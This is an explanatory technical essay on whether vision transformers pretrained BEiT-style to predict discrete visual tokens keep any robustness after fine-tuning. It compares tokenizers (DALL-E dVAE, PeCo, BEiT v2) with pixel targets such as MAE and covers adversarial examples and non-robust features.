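# Robustness of vision transformers pretrained by masked prediction of discrete visual tokens

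## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. These networks need a lot of training data, and labelled images cost money, so engineers commonly train them in two stages, first on a task that needs no labels and then on the labelled task they care about. Some first-stage tasks hide part of each image and train the network to predict what is missing. *BEIT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) proposed a variant in which the network predicts a visual token for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. A visual token is an integer that identifies one entry in a fixed list of 8,192 vectors (the codebook). A second network, the tokenizer, produces the correct tokens from the intact image.

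A visual token holds far less information than the image patch it stands for. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours holds 768 numbers, or 6,144 bits at the usual eight bits per number, while a choice among 8,192 entries carries 13 bits. The token therefore leaves out most of the fine variation from pixel to pixel. Bao and colleagues intended this, because in their view a network that must reproduce raw pixels wastes capacity on short-range, high-frequency detail. A network trained to predict tokens might also be more robust, since some well-known failures of image classifiers come from sensitivity to detail that people do not notice.

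After pretraining, engineers discard the tokenizer and train the transformer on labelled images. The transformer takes raw pixels as input in both stages, but the tokens it had to predict during pretraining were coarse. Nothing in the second stage rewards it for ignoring fine detail, and Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* that discarding the tokens undermines robustness for this reason. The question is whether any robustness survives the second stage.

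### From an image to 196 patches

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT. The ViT cuts an image of height H and width W into patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. At the common image size of 224 by 224, patches of 16 by 16 form a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches.

The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to get a vector. It then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. In the Base-size model these vectors also have 768 entries, so this first step need not lose any information. A small change to the pixels produces a proportionally small change in the vector.

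The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model and 24 in the Large one. In each layer, self-attention replaces every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, where the weights depend on how well the vectors match. Information can therefore pass between opposite corners of the image from the first layer on. Convolutional networks, the older design, build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A ViT has to learn most of this from examples, so it benefits from more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the Large model only on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs in a thousand classes, it reached 76.5% accuracy. The same design reached 87.1% when it was first trained on 303 million images.

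### Pretraining, fine-tuning and linear probing

Pretraining is the first of the two stages, and fine-tuning is the second. In fine-tuning, engineers replace the network's output layer with one that fits the labelled task, then continue training all the weights. Linear probing is a test of what pretraining achieved that takes less compute than fine-tuning. It freezes every pretrained weight and trains only a linear classifier on top.

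Fine-tuning and linear probing can give very different results. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) pretrained a Large ViT to reconstruct hidden pixels. It scored 84.9% on ImageNet with fine-tuning but 73.5% with a linear probe. During pretraining, a small extra network called the decoder produces the pixels. Deepening the decoder from one block to eight raised the linear-probe score from 65.5% to 73.5% but barely changed fine-tuned accuracy (from 84.8% to 84.9%). The researchers called the two measures "largely uncorrelated".

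A linear probe tests the features that pretraining produced, with the pretrained weights frozen. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so a fine-tuned model may have kept, changed or replaced those features. A robustness result obtained with frozen weights therefore may not hold for the fine-tuned model that people deploy.

### Masked image modelling

The idea of hiding parts of the input came from work on language. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the word pieces in a text and trained a transformer to predict each one from the words on both sides, choosing from a vocabulary of 30,000. They then fine-tuned all the weights on tasks such as question answering. Masked image modelling applies the same idea to images by training a network to predict something about hidden patches from the visible ones.

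Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried a simple version of masked prediction in their original ViT paper. They corrupted half of the patches and trained the network to predict the average colour of each corrupted patch from 512 possible colours. A Base model pretrained this way reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch and 4 points worse than pretraining with labels.

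Masked prediction is harder to set up for images than for text, for two reasons. First, images are redundant. A network can fill in a missing patch of sky by copying the sky next to it, whereas guessing a missing word usually takes some understanding. He et al. dealt with this by hiding 75% of the patches. Second, images have no ready-made vocabulary, so researchers must choose what the network predicts for a hidden patch (the prediction target). The options include raw pixels, the features of another trained network, and the visual tokens of Bao et al. Tokens are closest to the language case because the network again chooses from a fixed list.

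### Two kinds of robustness

Researchers use the word "robust" for two properties that need separating.

One is robustness to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training images and the images a model is later used on. Mao and colleagues trained a Base-size ViT on ImageNet photographs, and it correctly classified 78.7% of unseen photographs but only 28.6% of black-and-white sketches of the same thousand categories. The sketches were a different kind of picture from the training photographs, but nobody had designed them to fool the model.

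The other is robustness to adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that somebody computes in order to make the model err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast recipe. Work out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then move every value by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

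perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error on image x with true label y, θ is the network's weights, and ∇ₓ J contains the slope of the error with respect to each pixel value. Their best-known picture shows a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change too slight to notice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it.

The usual measure here is robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated strength. Accuracy can fall sharply as the strength increases. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It scored 95.25% on untouched test images, 4.49% when the attacker could move each image by a distance of 0.25, and zero at 0.5.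 Distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by little more than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

Success at one kind of robustness need not bring the other, and the definitions are enough to see why. Write C(x) for the model's answer on image x:

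- accuracy under shift = the average, over new images, of [C(x) = y]
- robust accuracy = the average, over test images, of the worst value of [C(x + δ) = y] for any change δ no larger than ε

The brackets equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first quantity is an average over images collected without regard to the model, while the second requires a search for the worst case around each image. A network could classify most sketches correctly but misclassify a point very close to each one, and the average over sketches would not include those points. A network could also give the same correct answer everywhere within ε of each photograph but fail on sketches, because a sketch differs from any photograph by far more than ε.

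*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also points out that theoretical guarantees that pretrained features will work well on natural images do not extend to adversarial examples, which are not drawn from the natural distribution. Still, Ilyas and colleagues mention earlier work that links a classifier's adversarial robustness to its robustness under random noise, one of the shifts that benchmarks test. The two properties are therefore related, but a gain on one measure is at most a hint about the other.

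### Features that predict the label and break easily

A network that classifies 95% of images correctly can lose most of its accuracy when the images are changed in ways nobody can see. Ilyas and colleagues argued that this happens because such changes act on real, predictive patterns in the data. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they first define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number.

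- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive ρ.
- It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who picks the worst permitted change for each image: the average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ) is at least some positive γ.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and the attacker can push the second average below zero, so that the feature now points to the wrong label.

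This can happen when a feature adds up a faint pattern across the whole image. Suppose f adds some of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image and subtracts the rest. A change of one brightness step is invisible, but if every value changes by one step in the harmful direction, the effects add up, and f shifts as much as it would if about 12 values went from black to full brightness.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of useful feature. It lowers the error using any feature that predicts the label, whether that is an ear, a tail or a faint texture.

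To test whether non-robust features really carry information about the label, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only reliable clue:

1. They trained a standard classifier on ordinary images.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class along by one. Under the fixed rule every dog becomes a "frog" and every cat a "deer".
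3. They nudged the image, within the small budget, until the classifier assigned it to the target class.
4. They relabelled the nudged image as the target class. To a person it looks like an ordinary picture of a dog with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on the original, untouched test images with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset, 9 broad classes |
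|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Nudged images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Nudged images, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The fixed-target row is more informative, even though its numbers are lower. There the visible shapes consistently point to the wrong answer, so a classifier that had learned from shapes would call test dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it learned something else from the nudges that also occurs in real photographs of the target class.

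Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that a little of the accuracy in the random-target result can come from robust features that leak in with the nudges. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. So non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, but perhaps not the only one. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, superposition, in which a network packs more features into its vectors than they have dimensions.

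The challenge from Li and colleagues bears most directly on masked pretraining. They took images containing only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier (one trained on labels) and used them to train four kinds of model: a supervised one, a masked image model and two others that learn without labels. They then measured each model's accuracy with a linear probe and compared it with what the same method achieves when trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four kept 30.7% of its normal accuracy, compared with 79.1% for the worst model trained on robust features. The supervised model did well when trained on the non-robust images, but the other three did much worse. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training.

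If that is right, the fragile patterns that supervised classifiers depend on are of little use in masked pretraining, which is encouraging. But the masked model in the test predicted pixels, so the result may not carry over to token prediction. Fine-tuning is also supervised training, where those patterns do help.

### What "pixel-level" adds

Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features relative to a set of permitted changes, but they don't specify how fine the fragile pattern is. Calling such a feature "pixel-level" adds the claim that the pattern lies in small variations of individual pixel values, which a ViT's first matrix passes on and a 13-bit token mostly cannot hold. Mao and colleagues meant something like this by "non-robust nuisances in the pixel tokens", where "pixel tokens" are the vectors that the ViT computes from raw patches.

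The claim is plausible, though the experiment with relabelled images does not establish it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests only that people may fail to recognise non-robust features because these are high-frequency patterns spread across the image. There is some evidence that fine detail helps a classifier. When He and colleagues replaced the pixel target with a compressed version of each patch that dropped the finest variation, fine-tuned accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.6% and linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 72.3%. Labelled fine-tuning would be expected to exploit such useful detail, even if the pretraining target left it out. If some fragile patterns are coarser than a pixel or two, the tokens may encode them as well, and predicting tokens would then offer no protection against them even before the tokenizer is removed.

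## How does pretraining by token prediction work, and what is thrown away afterwards?

Bao and colleagues trained only BEiT's transformer. They used the already trained tokenizer from DALL-E, OpenAI's system for generating pictures from captions, which Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) described in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*.

### Where the tokens come from

DALL-E's tokenizer is the encoder of a discrete variational autoencoder (dVAE), a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The encoder, a convolutional network, turns a 256 by 256 pixel image into a 32 by 32 grid and gives 8,192 scores at each position, one for every entry in the codebook. The decoder reconstructs the pixels from the chosen entries. Ramesh and colleagues trained both networks on the images from 250 million image-caption pairs, without the captions.

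Choosing the entry with the highest score causes a problem in training. A slight change in the scores either leaves the choice as it was or switches it outright, so there is no slope for the training procedure to follow. The Gumbel-softmax method gets round this by passing the decoder a weighted mixture of all the entries during training. The weight of entry k is

w_k = exp((s_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((s_j + g_j)/τ)

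where s_k is the entry's score, g_k is random noise and τ is a number called the temperature. Suppose two entries have noisy scores that differ by 0.5. At τ = 1 the better one gets 1.65 times the weight of the other. At τ = 1/16 it gets about 3,000 times the weight, so the mixture is almost a single choice. Ramesh and colleagues lowered τ from 1 to 1/16 over the first 150,000 training steps. Once training is over, the tokenizer adds no noise and simply returns the index of the top-scoring entry.

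An older design, the VQ-VAE, assigns each encoder output to one codebook entry from the start, whereas the dVAE produces probabilities over all the entries (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). The dVAE's training also penalizes those probabilities for straying from an even spread over the codebook. Ramesh and colleagues gave this penalty 6.6 times its standard weight and found that the encoder used the codebook better and the reconstructions ended up closer to the originals.

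The reconstructions stay recognisable but lose some of the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a shop front and the thin lines of a drawing. Training rewards the dVAE only for matching pixels, and nothing in it refers to what the objects are. (Later tokenizers, such as the one that Peng, Dong and colleagues (2022) built for BEiT's successor, aim for tokens that carry more meaning.)

### One image through pretraining

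For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the tokenizer produces a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, one for each of the transformer's 196 patches. The tokenizer shrinks each side of an image eightfold, so a 14 by 14 grid implies that it works from a copy of 112 by 112 pixels. That copy has a quarter of the pixels that the transformer receives, so some fine detail is lost before tokenization.

The next step is to choose which patches to hide. Bao and colleagues hide at most 75 of the 196, which is 38% and which they round to 40%. They hide rectangular blocks instead of scattered patches:

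1. Draw a block size of at least 16 patches.
2. Draw an aspect ratio between 0.3 and 1/0.3, or about 3.3.
3. Place the block at a random position in the grid.
4. Repeat until enough patches are hidden.

A block of 30 patches with a ratio of 1.2, for example, is √(30 × 1.2) = 6 patches high and √(30 / 1.2) = 5 patches wide. It covers 96 by 80 pixels, and the patches in its middle have no visible neighbour for the network to copy from.

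The network replaces each hidden patch's vector with the mask embedding, a learned vector of 768 numbers. This embedding is the same for every hidden patch, but the network still adds a position vector, so the hidden positions remain distinguishable. The 121 visible patches enter as ordinary pixels. All 196 vectors, plus one extra vector that belongs to no patch, then pass through the 12 layers of the Base model.

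For each hidden patch i, the last layer outputs a vector h_i. A prediction head multiplies it by a matrix W, adds an offset b, and converts the resulting 8,192 scores into probabilities:

p(z | masked image) = softmax(W h_i + b)

The loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to each correct token z_i:

loss = − Σ ln p(z_i | masked image), summed over the hidden patches

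If the head gives all 8,192 tokens the same probability, the loss for each hidden patch is ln 8192, or about 9.01 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), which adds up to 676 nats for 75 patches. If the head instead gives the correct token a probability of 10% for every hidden patch, the loss falls to 2.30 nats per patch, or 173 in total. The loss cannot reach zero, because many different contents could plausibly fill the same gap.

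The loss penalizes probability placed on any wrong token equally, whether that token stands for almost the same blue as the correct one or for brick. This matters because patches with similar content can receive different tokens, as *A Survey on Masked Autoencoder for Self-supervised Learning in Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes.

Bao and colleagues ran the procedure for 800 passes (epochs) through the ImageNet training images, which took about five days on 16 graphics processors.

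### The loss as part of a variational bound

Bao and colleagues also derive their loss from a standard result about autoencoders. Write x for the image, x̃ for its masked version and z for the tokens. Then

ln p(x | x̃) ≥ E[ln p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x), p(z | x̃)]

Here q(z | x) is the tokenizer, p(x | z) is its decoder, and p(z | x̃) is the transformer with its prediction head. The first term on the right measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image from tokens drawn from q. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the transformer's probabilities, computed from the masked image, differ from the tokenizer's, computed from the whole image.

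Training the dVAE raises the first term, using a uniform distribution over the codebook in place of the transformer's predictions. Training the transformer then shrinks the second term, the divergence, while the tokenizer and decoder stay fixed. Bao and colleagues simplify the divergence by placing all of the tokenizer's probability on its top choice ẑ. Only one term of the divergence then remains, 1 × ln(1 / p(ẑ | x̃)) = −ln p(ẑ | x̃), which is the same negative logarithm as in the loss.

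The derivation fits BEiT's actual training only loosely. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the inequality holds only when the divergence has a weight of 1, and they trained the tokenizer with a weight of 6.6. The bound also covers all 196 tokens, whereas BEiT's loss counts only the hidden ones. The derivation is still useful for the question of robustness because it shows that pixel detail appears only in the first term, which is already fixed when the transformer's training begins. The transformer's loss therefore doesn't penalize it for ignoring detail that the tokens leave out, or for using such detail in the visible patches if that helps it predict the tokens.

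### What goes and what stays

| Stage | What enters the transformer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pixels of 121 patches, mask embedding in 75 places | Tokens of the 75 hidden patches |
| Fine-tuning | Pixels of all 196 patches | Class label |
| Use | Pixels of all 196 patches | None supplied |

Bao and colleagues kept the visual tokens out of the transformer's input to preserve the raw pixels, and they contrast this with iGPT, an earlier model that used clustered colours as both input and output.

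When pretraining ends, four components drop out:

- The tokenizer has about 54 million weights, by the count in *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2021). Its codebook goes with it, although the transformer only ever had to predict index numbers and never received the codebook's vectors.
- The tokenizer's decoder was already idle. Its only job was to help train the tokenizer, and a diagram in the BEiT paper marks it as unused during pretraining.
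- The prediction head is a matrix of 8,192 by 768 numbers with 8,192 offsets, about 6.3 million weights in all.
- The mask embedding has no further use once every patch is visible.

Bao and colleagues keep the matrix that turns patches into vectors, the position vectors and all 12 layers, which together have about 86 million weights. For classification, they average the output vectors of the 196 patches and feed the result to a new linear classifier. Fine-tuning lasts 100 epochs. Each layer's learning rate is 0.65 times that of the layer above it, so the lowest layer's rate is less than 1% of the top layer's. The layers nearest the input therefore probably change less during fine-tuning than those near the output.

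Some of what served token prediction stays in the model after the head is removed. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, observe that BEiT uses a single network both to represent the image and to solve the prediction task, without separating the two. In Bao and colleagues' own linear probes, the best features for classification came from layer 9 of 12 in the Base model and layer 14 of 24 in the Large one, which suggests that the later layers had specialised in predicting tokens. Fine-tuning starts from a model that still includes those layers.

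### Tokens against pixels in BEiT

Bao and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by pretraining several variants of the Base model for 300 epochs each and then fine-tuning them on ImageNet.

| Variant | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| BEiT as designed | 82.86% |
| Scattered patches hidden instead of blocks | 82.77% |
| Pixels predicted instead of tokens | 81.04% |
| Pixels predicted, scattered patches hidden | 80.50% |
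| Tokens predicted for all patches, some hidden | 82.59% |
| Tokens predicted for all patches, none hidden | 81.67% |

DeiT-B, a ViT of the same size trained on ImageNet labels without pretraining, reaches 81.8% accuracy. Pretraining by predicting tokens gave accuracy about one percentage point higher than this, while pretraining by predicting pixels gave lower accuracy than no pretraining. Bao and colleagues concluded that token prediction is "the key ingredient of BEIT".

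The last row of the table complicates that conclusion, because with nothing hidden the transformer only has to imitate the tokenizer, and the resulting model is no better than DeiT-B. The tokens therefore helped when the network had to infer them from the rest of the image, and not simply because they passed on what the tokenizer had learned. Hiding blocks instead of scattered patches also made more difference for pixels (0.54 points) than for tokens (0.09 points), as one would expect if a network can often predict pixels by continuing the neighbouring colours.

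Extra training data explains little of the 1.8-point gap between predicting tokens and predicting pixels. DALL-E's tokenizer had been trained on 250 million images from outside ImageNet, which the pixel variant did not use. But when Bao and colleagues replaced that tokenizer with one trained only on ImageNet, BEiT still reached 82.70%.

### The masked autoencoder

Later in 2021, He and colleagues introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), which predicts pixels. Its design differs from BEiT's in three ways.

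MAE hides far more of the image than BEiT does, masking 147 of the 196 patches at random and leaving only 49 visible. BEiT's blockwise masking worked less well for MAE with a Large model, where masking 75% of the patches in blocks gave 82.8% accuracy, against 84.9% with random masking.

MAE also uses separate networks to represent the image and to fill in the hidden patches. The encoder, a ViT, processes only the 49 visible patches. A smaller decoder then receives the 49 encoded vectors together with 147 copies of a mask embedding, and outputs 768 pixel values for each hidden patch. The loss is the mean squared difference from the true values, counted only on hidden patches. After pretraining, engineers keep the encoder and discard the decoder. The encoder therefore receives only real patches, both in pretraining and in use. When He and colleagues gave the encoder mask embeddings as well,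 fine-tuned accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.2% and linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 59.6%. Leaving mask embeddings out of the encoder also saves computation, and MAE runs 3.5 times as fast per epoch as BEiT.

The best version of MAE predicts normalised pixels. For each hidden patch, He and colleagues subtract the patch's mean pixel value and divide by its standard deviation. This removes overall brightness and contrast from the target and leaves the pattern within the patch, so a faint ripple in water counts as much as a sharp edge. Normalising raised the Large model's accuracy from 84.9% to 85.4%.

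After 1,600 epochs of pretraining, MAE's Base model reached 83.6% with fine-tuning, compared with 83.2% for BEiT's after 800. The Large models scored 85.9% and 85.2%. MAE had twice as many epochs, so its small lead is weak evidence about which target is better. But a network can clearly gain a great deal from pretraining by predicting pixels, which BEiT's ablation had suggested was not possible.

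### How much of BEiT's conclusion survives

A fairer test changes only the target. He and colleagues did this by making MAE's decoder predict DALL-E's tokens. *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which predicts pixels with one linear layer, also compared targets, using Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. *Masked Feature Prediction* compared ten targets, most of them with the same Base-size ViT and training recipe.

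| Method and model | Pixels | Tokens | Gain from tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT, Base (Bao and colleagues) | 81.0% | 82.9% | +1.8 |
| BEiT, Large, rerun by He and colleagues | 83.5% | 85.2% | +1.7 |
| Single recipe, Base (*Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*) | 82.5% | 82.8% | +0.3 |
| SimMIM, Swin-B (Xie and colleagues) | 82.8% | 82.7% | −0.1 |
| MAE, Base, raw pixels (He and colleagues) | 83.3% | 83.6% | +0.3 |
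| MAE, Base, normalised pixels (He and colleagues) | 83.6% | 83.6% | 0.0 |
| MAE, Large, normalised pixels (He and colleagues) | 85.9% | 85.7% | −0.2 |

Predicting tokens has a large advantage only in BEiT's own setup, where He and colleagues reproduced it with the official code on a larger model. In other setups the advantage shrinks to a few tenths of a point or disappears, and He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between predicting tokens and predicting normalised pixels. Token prediction was the key ingredient of BEiT, as its inventors wrote, but masked image modelling in general can work without it.

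The reason predicting pixels failed in BEiT's setup is less clear. The lack of a separate decoder like MAE's can't fully explain it, because SimMIM also lacks one. Like BEiT, SimMIM feeds mask embeddings through the main network, yet it reached 83.8% with a Base ViT predicting raw pixels. Blockwise masking doesn't explain the failure either, since Xie and colleagues tried it with pixel prediction and got results close to their best. The cause may be details of the loss and training settings, which differ among all these methods.

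Continuous targets can also work well. In *Masked Feature Prediction*, the Base model scored 83.6% when it predicted histograms of edge directions and 84.0% when it predicted the features of DINO, a network trained without labels, compared with 82.8% for discrete tokens. The histograms are a hand-designed summary of a patch and need no tokenizer.

Comparing the robustness of the published BEiT and MAE models doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens, because the models also differ in how much of the image is hidden, whether mask embeddings pass through the part of the network kept after pretraining, and how long they were trained. Comparing MAE trained to predict tokens with MAE trained to predict normalised pixels would isolate that effect much better.

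Later work gives some support to Bao and colleagues' worry that pixel prediction wastes capacity. Yang, Li and colleagues found in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) that the best general features of a 32-layer MAE encoder appear as early as layer 20. They suspect that MAE's decoder is too small to reconstruct the pixels alone, so the encoder's last layers do part of the reconstruction. They kept pixels as the target but deepened the decoder, hid larger blocks, added extra vectors to summarise the whole image, and trained on 2 billion web images. On indoor scenes, a depth estimator using the resulting frozen encoder had an error of 0.268, compared with 0.465 using MAE and 0.320 using DINOv3, a leading model that learns by matching features instead of pixels.

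## Does it matter which tokenizer supplies the targets?

When He and colleagues trained MAE to predict DALL-E's tokens, it did no better than with normalised pixels. They tested only one tokenizer, though, and researchers have since built others that keep different information about the image. The best of these use features from a network that has already learned to tell images apart, and they raise BEiT's fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet by almost two points. Tokenizers that work only from pixels mostly perform about equally well, and one of them has a vocabulary of random vectors. Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it bears on robustness only indirectly.

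### Vector quantization

DALL-E's tokenizer picks the codebook entry with the highest score. Most later tokenizers use vector quantization, in which an encoder turns each region of an image into a vector and the closest codebook entry supplies the token. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *PeCo*, write it as

k* = argmin_k ‖z − e_k‖, and z_q = e_k*

where z is the encoder's vector, e_1 to e_K are the codebook entries, k* is the token and z_q is the vector that takes the place of z.

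Quantization erases most small differences between regions and magnifies a few. Suppose the codebook has three entries in two dimensions, e_1 = (1, 0), e_2 = (0, 1) and e_3 = (−1, 0). If a region has z = (0.8, 0.3), its squared distances from the entries are 0.13, 1.13 and 3.33, so its token is 1. A second region with z = (0.9, −0.2) also gets token 1, so the tokens don't distinguish the two regions. The vectors (0.52, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.52) are almost the same point, but they lie on opposite sides of a border and get tokens 1 and 2.

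As with DALL-E's tokenizer, the choice of entry gives training no slope to follow. The usual remedy here is to copy the slope at the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output, as if quantization had changed nothing. The VQ-VAE's loss then has three terms:

loss = pixel error + ‖sg[z] − z_q‖² + β ‖sg[z_q] − z‖²

Here sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the bracketed quantity as fixed. In the example, the middle term pulls the entry (1, 0) towards (0.8, 0.3), and the last term pulls the encoder's output towards (1, 0). Dong and colleagues set β to 0.25.

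### What the tokens must preserve

Tokenizers differ mainly in the error they minimise. The VQ-VAE and the DALL-E tokenizer are trained to reproduce pixels. Dong and colleagues argue that pixel error is a poor measure of visual similarity, because blurring an image changes its look a lot but its pixel values only a little, while shifting it slightly does the reverse. Two patches that look alike to a person can therefore get unrelated tokens.

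Their tokenizer, PeCo (for "perceptual codebook"), keeps the pixel error and adds a perceptual loss:

L_percep = Σ_l ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x̂)‖² / (C_l H_l W_l)

A pretrained network processes both the original image x and the reconstruction x̂. Its activations at layer l are f_l, with dimensions C_l, H_l and W_l. Dong and colleagues used four layers of a ViT trained with MoCo v3, a method that uses pairs of altered copies of the same image and needs no labels.

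PeCo then pretrained Base models with BEiT's recipe. Fine-tuned accuracy was 82.9% when the tokenizer was trained on pixel error alone, practically the same as with DALL-E's tokens, and 84.1% when the perceptual loss was added. Only the tokenizer's loss differed, so this is good evidence that the content of the tokens matters. The choice between two convolutional networks for the perceptual loss made almost no difference (84.0% and 84.1%). PeCo's tokens also helped in MAE's design, where DALL-E's had not. After 800 epochs they gave 84.2%, against 83.4% for MAE with pixels.

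Dong and colleagues also measured how much the tokens reveal about an image's class. They trained a linear classifier on the average of each image's codebook vectors, and gave the decoders' reconstructions to a small classifier that scores 72.2% on the original photographs.

| Tokenizer | Linear classifier on codebook vectors | Small classifier on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 6.1% | 18.2% |
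| PeCo without perceptual loss | 10.2% | 17.9% |
| PeCo | 29.7% | 51.7% |

Some of the loss in the last column may come from artefacts that confuse the classifier rather than from missing information. Even so, the codebook vectors of the pixel-trained tokenizers carry little information about what an image contains.

Accuracy was 84.1% with a perceptual loss weight of 0.3 or 1 but fell to 83.5% with a weight of 10, perhaps, as Dong and colleagues suggest, because the tokens lost local detail. They also added an adversarial loss, in which a second network is trained to tell reconstructions from real images. This made the reconstructions sharper, but accuracy fell to 83.9%. VQGAN, a tokenizer designed for generating images, combines pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses. *mc-BEiT* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) obtained 83.8% with VQGAN's tokens and 83.2% with DALL-E's.

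### BEiT v2's tokenizer

Peng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BEIT V2*, dropped pixels from the target altogether. Their tokenizer learns to reproduce the features of a teacher model, either CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, or DINO, which learned from ImageNet without labels. It processes an image in four steps:

1. A 12-layer ViT turns the image into 196 vectors, one per patch.
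2. The quantizer reduces each vector to 32 numbers and finds the best match among 8,192 entries.
3. A three-layer transformer, the decoder, receives the chosen entries and outputs a vector o_i for each patch.
4. Training compares o_i with t_i, the teacher's feature vector for the same patch.

The lookup in step 2 compares directions and ignores lengths:

z_i = argmin_j ‖ℓ(h_i) − ℓ(v_j)‖

where h_i is the encoder's vector, v_j is a codebook entry and ℓ divides a vector by its length. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, with θ the angle between them, so the nearest entry is the one with the highest cosine similarity. This can change the answer. Given the entries (1, 0) and (0, 3), the vector (0.5, 0.6) is closer to (1, 0) by ordinary distance (0.78 against 2.45). But its cosine similarity is higher with (0, 3), at 0.77 against 0.64.

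Training maximises the following sum over all patches and images:

cos(o_i, t_i) − ‖sg[ℓ(h_i)] − ℓ(v_z_i)‖² − ‖ℓ(h_i) − sg[ℓ(v_z_i)]‖²

The cosine term trains the decoder to match the teacher. As in the VQ-VAE, one squared distance moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's vector, and the other moves the encoder's vector towards the entry.

Vector quantization has a common failure called codebook collapse. Training improves only the entries that the encoder's vectors select, so a few popular entries can take over while the rest go to waste. Peng and colleagues counter this with the low-dimensional, length-free lookup, and they update each entry with a moving average, which makes training more stable. They varied the tokenizer's design and pretrained a Base model for 300 epochs with each version:

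| Encoder | Decoder layers | Numbers per entry | Reconstruction loss | Entries in use | Fine-tuned | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 32 | 0.183 | 100% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| Base | 1 | 32 | 0.164 | 100% | 84.7% | 78.5% |
| Base | 3 | 32 | 0.145 | 95% | 84.7% | 77.9% |
| Base | 6 | 32 | 0.136 | 77% | 84.6% | 63.0% |
| Base | 3 | 16 | 0.145 | 100% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| Base | 3 | 64 | 0.148 | 67% | 84.7% | 77.6% |

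The tokenizer with the most accurate reconstructions gave by far the worst linear-probe result. A likely reason is that a deep decoder can rebuild the teacher's features from less informative tokens. Fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed, staying between 84.6% and 84.7% with a Base encoder even when a third of the codebook went unused.

The teacher made more difference. With an additional loss that trains a summary vector for the whole image, the model reached 85.0% with CLIP as the teacher and 84.4% with DINO. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the teachers themselves, CLIP scored 84.9% and DINO 83.6%. The model taught by DINO therefore beat its teacher by 0.8 points, but the one taught by CLIP beat its teacher by only 0.1 (0.6 after 1,600 epochs). Much of BEiT v2's lead over BEiT may come from what CLIP learned from its 400 million images. This complicates any comparison on unfamiliar images,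 because a model pretrained on CLIP's tokens has indirect access to far more varied data than one pretrained on ImageNet pixels.

Making the targets discrete seems to add little to fine-tuned accuracy. MVP, which trains a network to copy a teacher's continuous features at the masked positions, reached 84.4% after 300 epochs, compared with 84.7% for BEiT v2 without the summary-vector loss.

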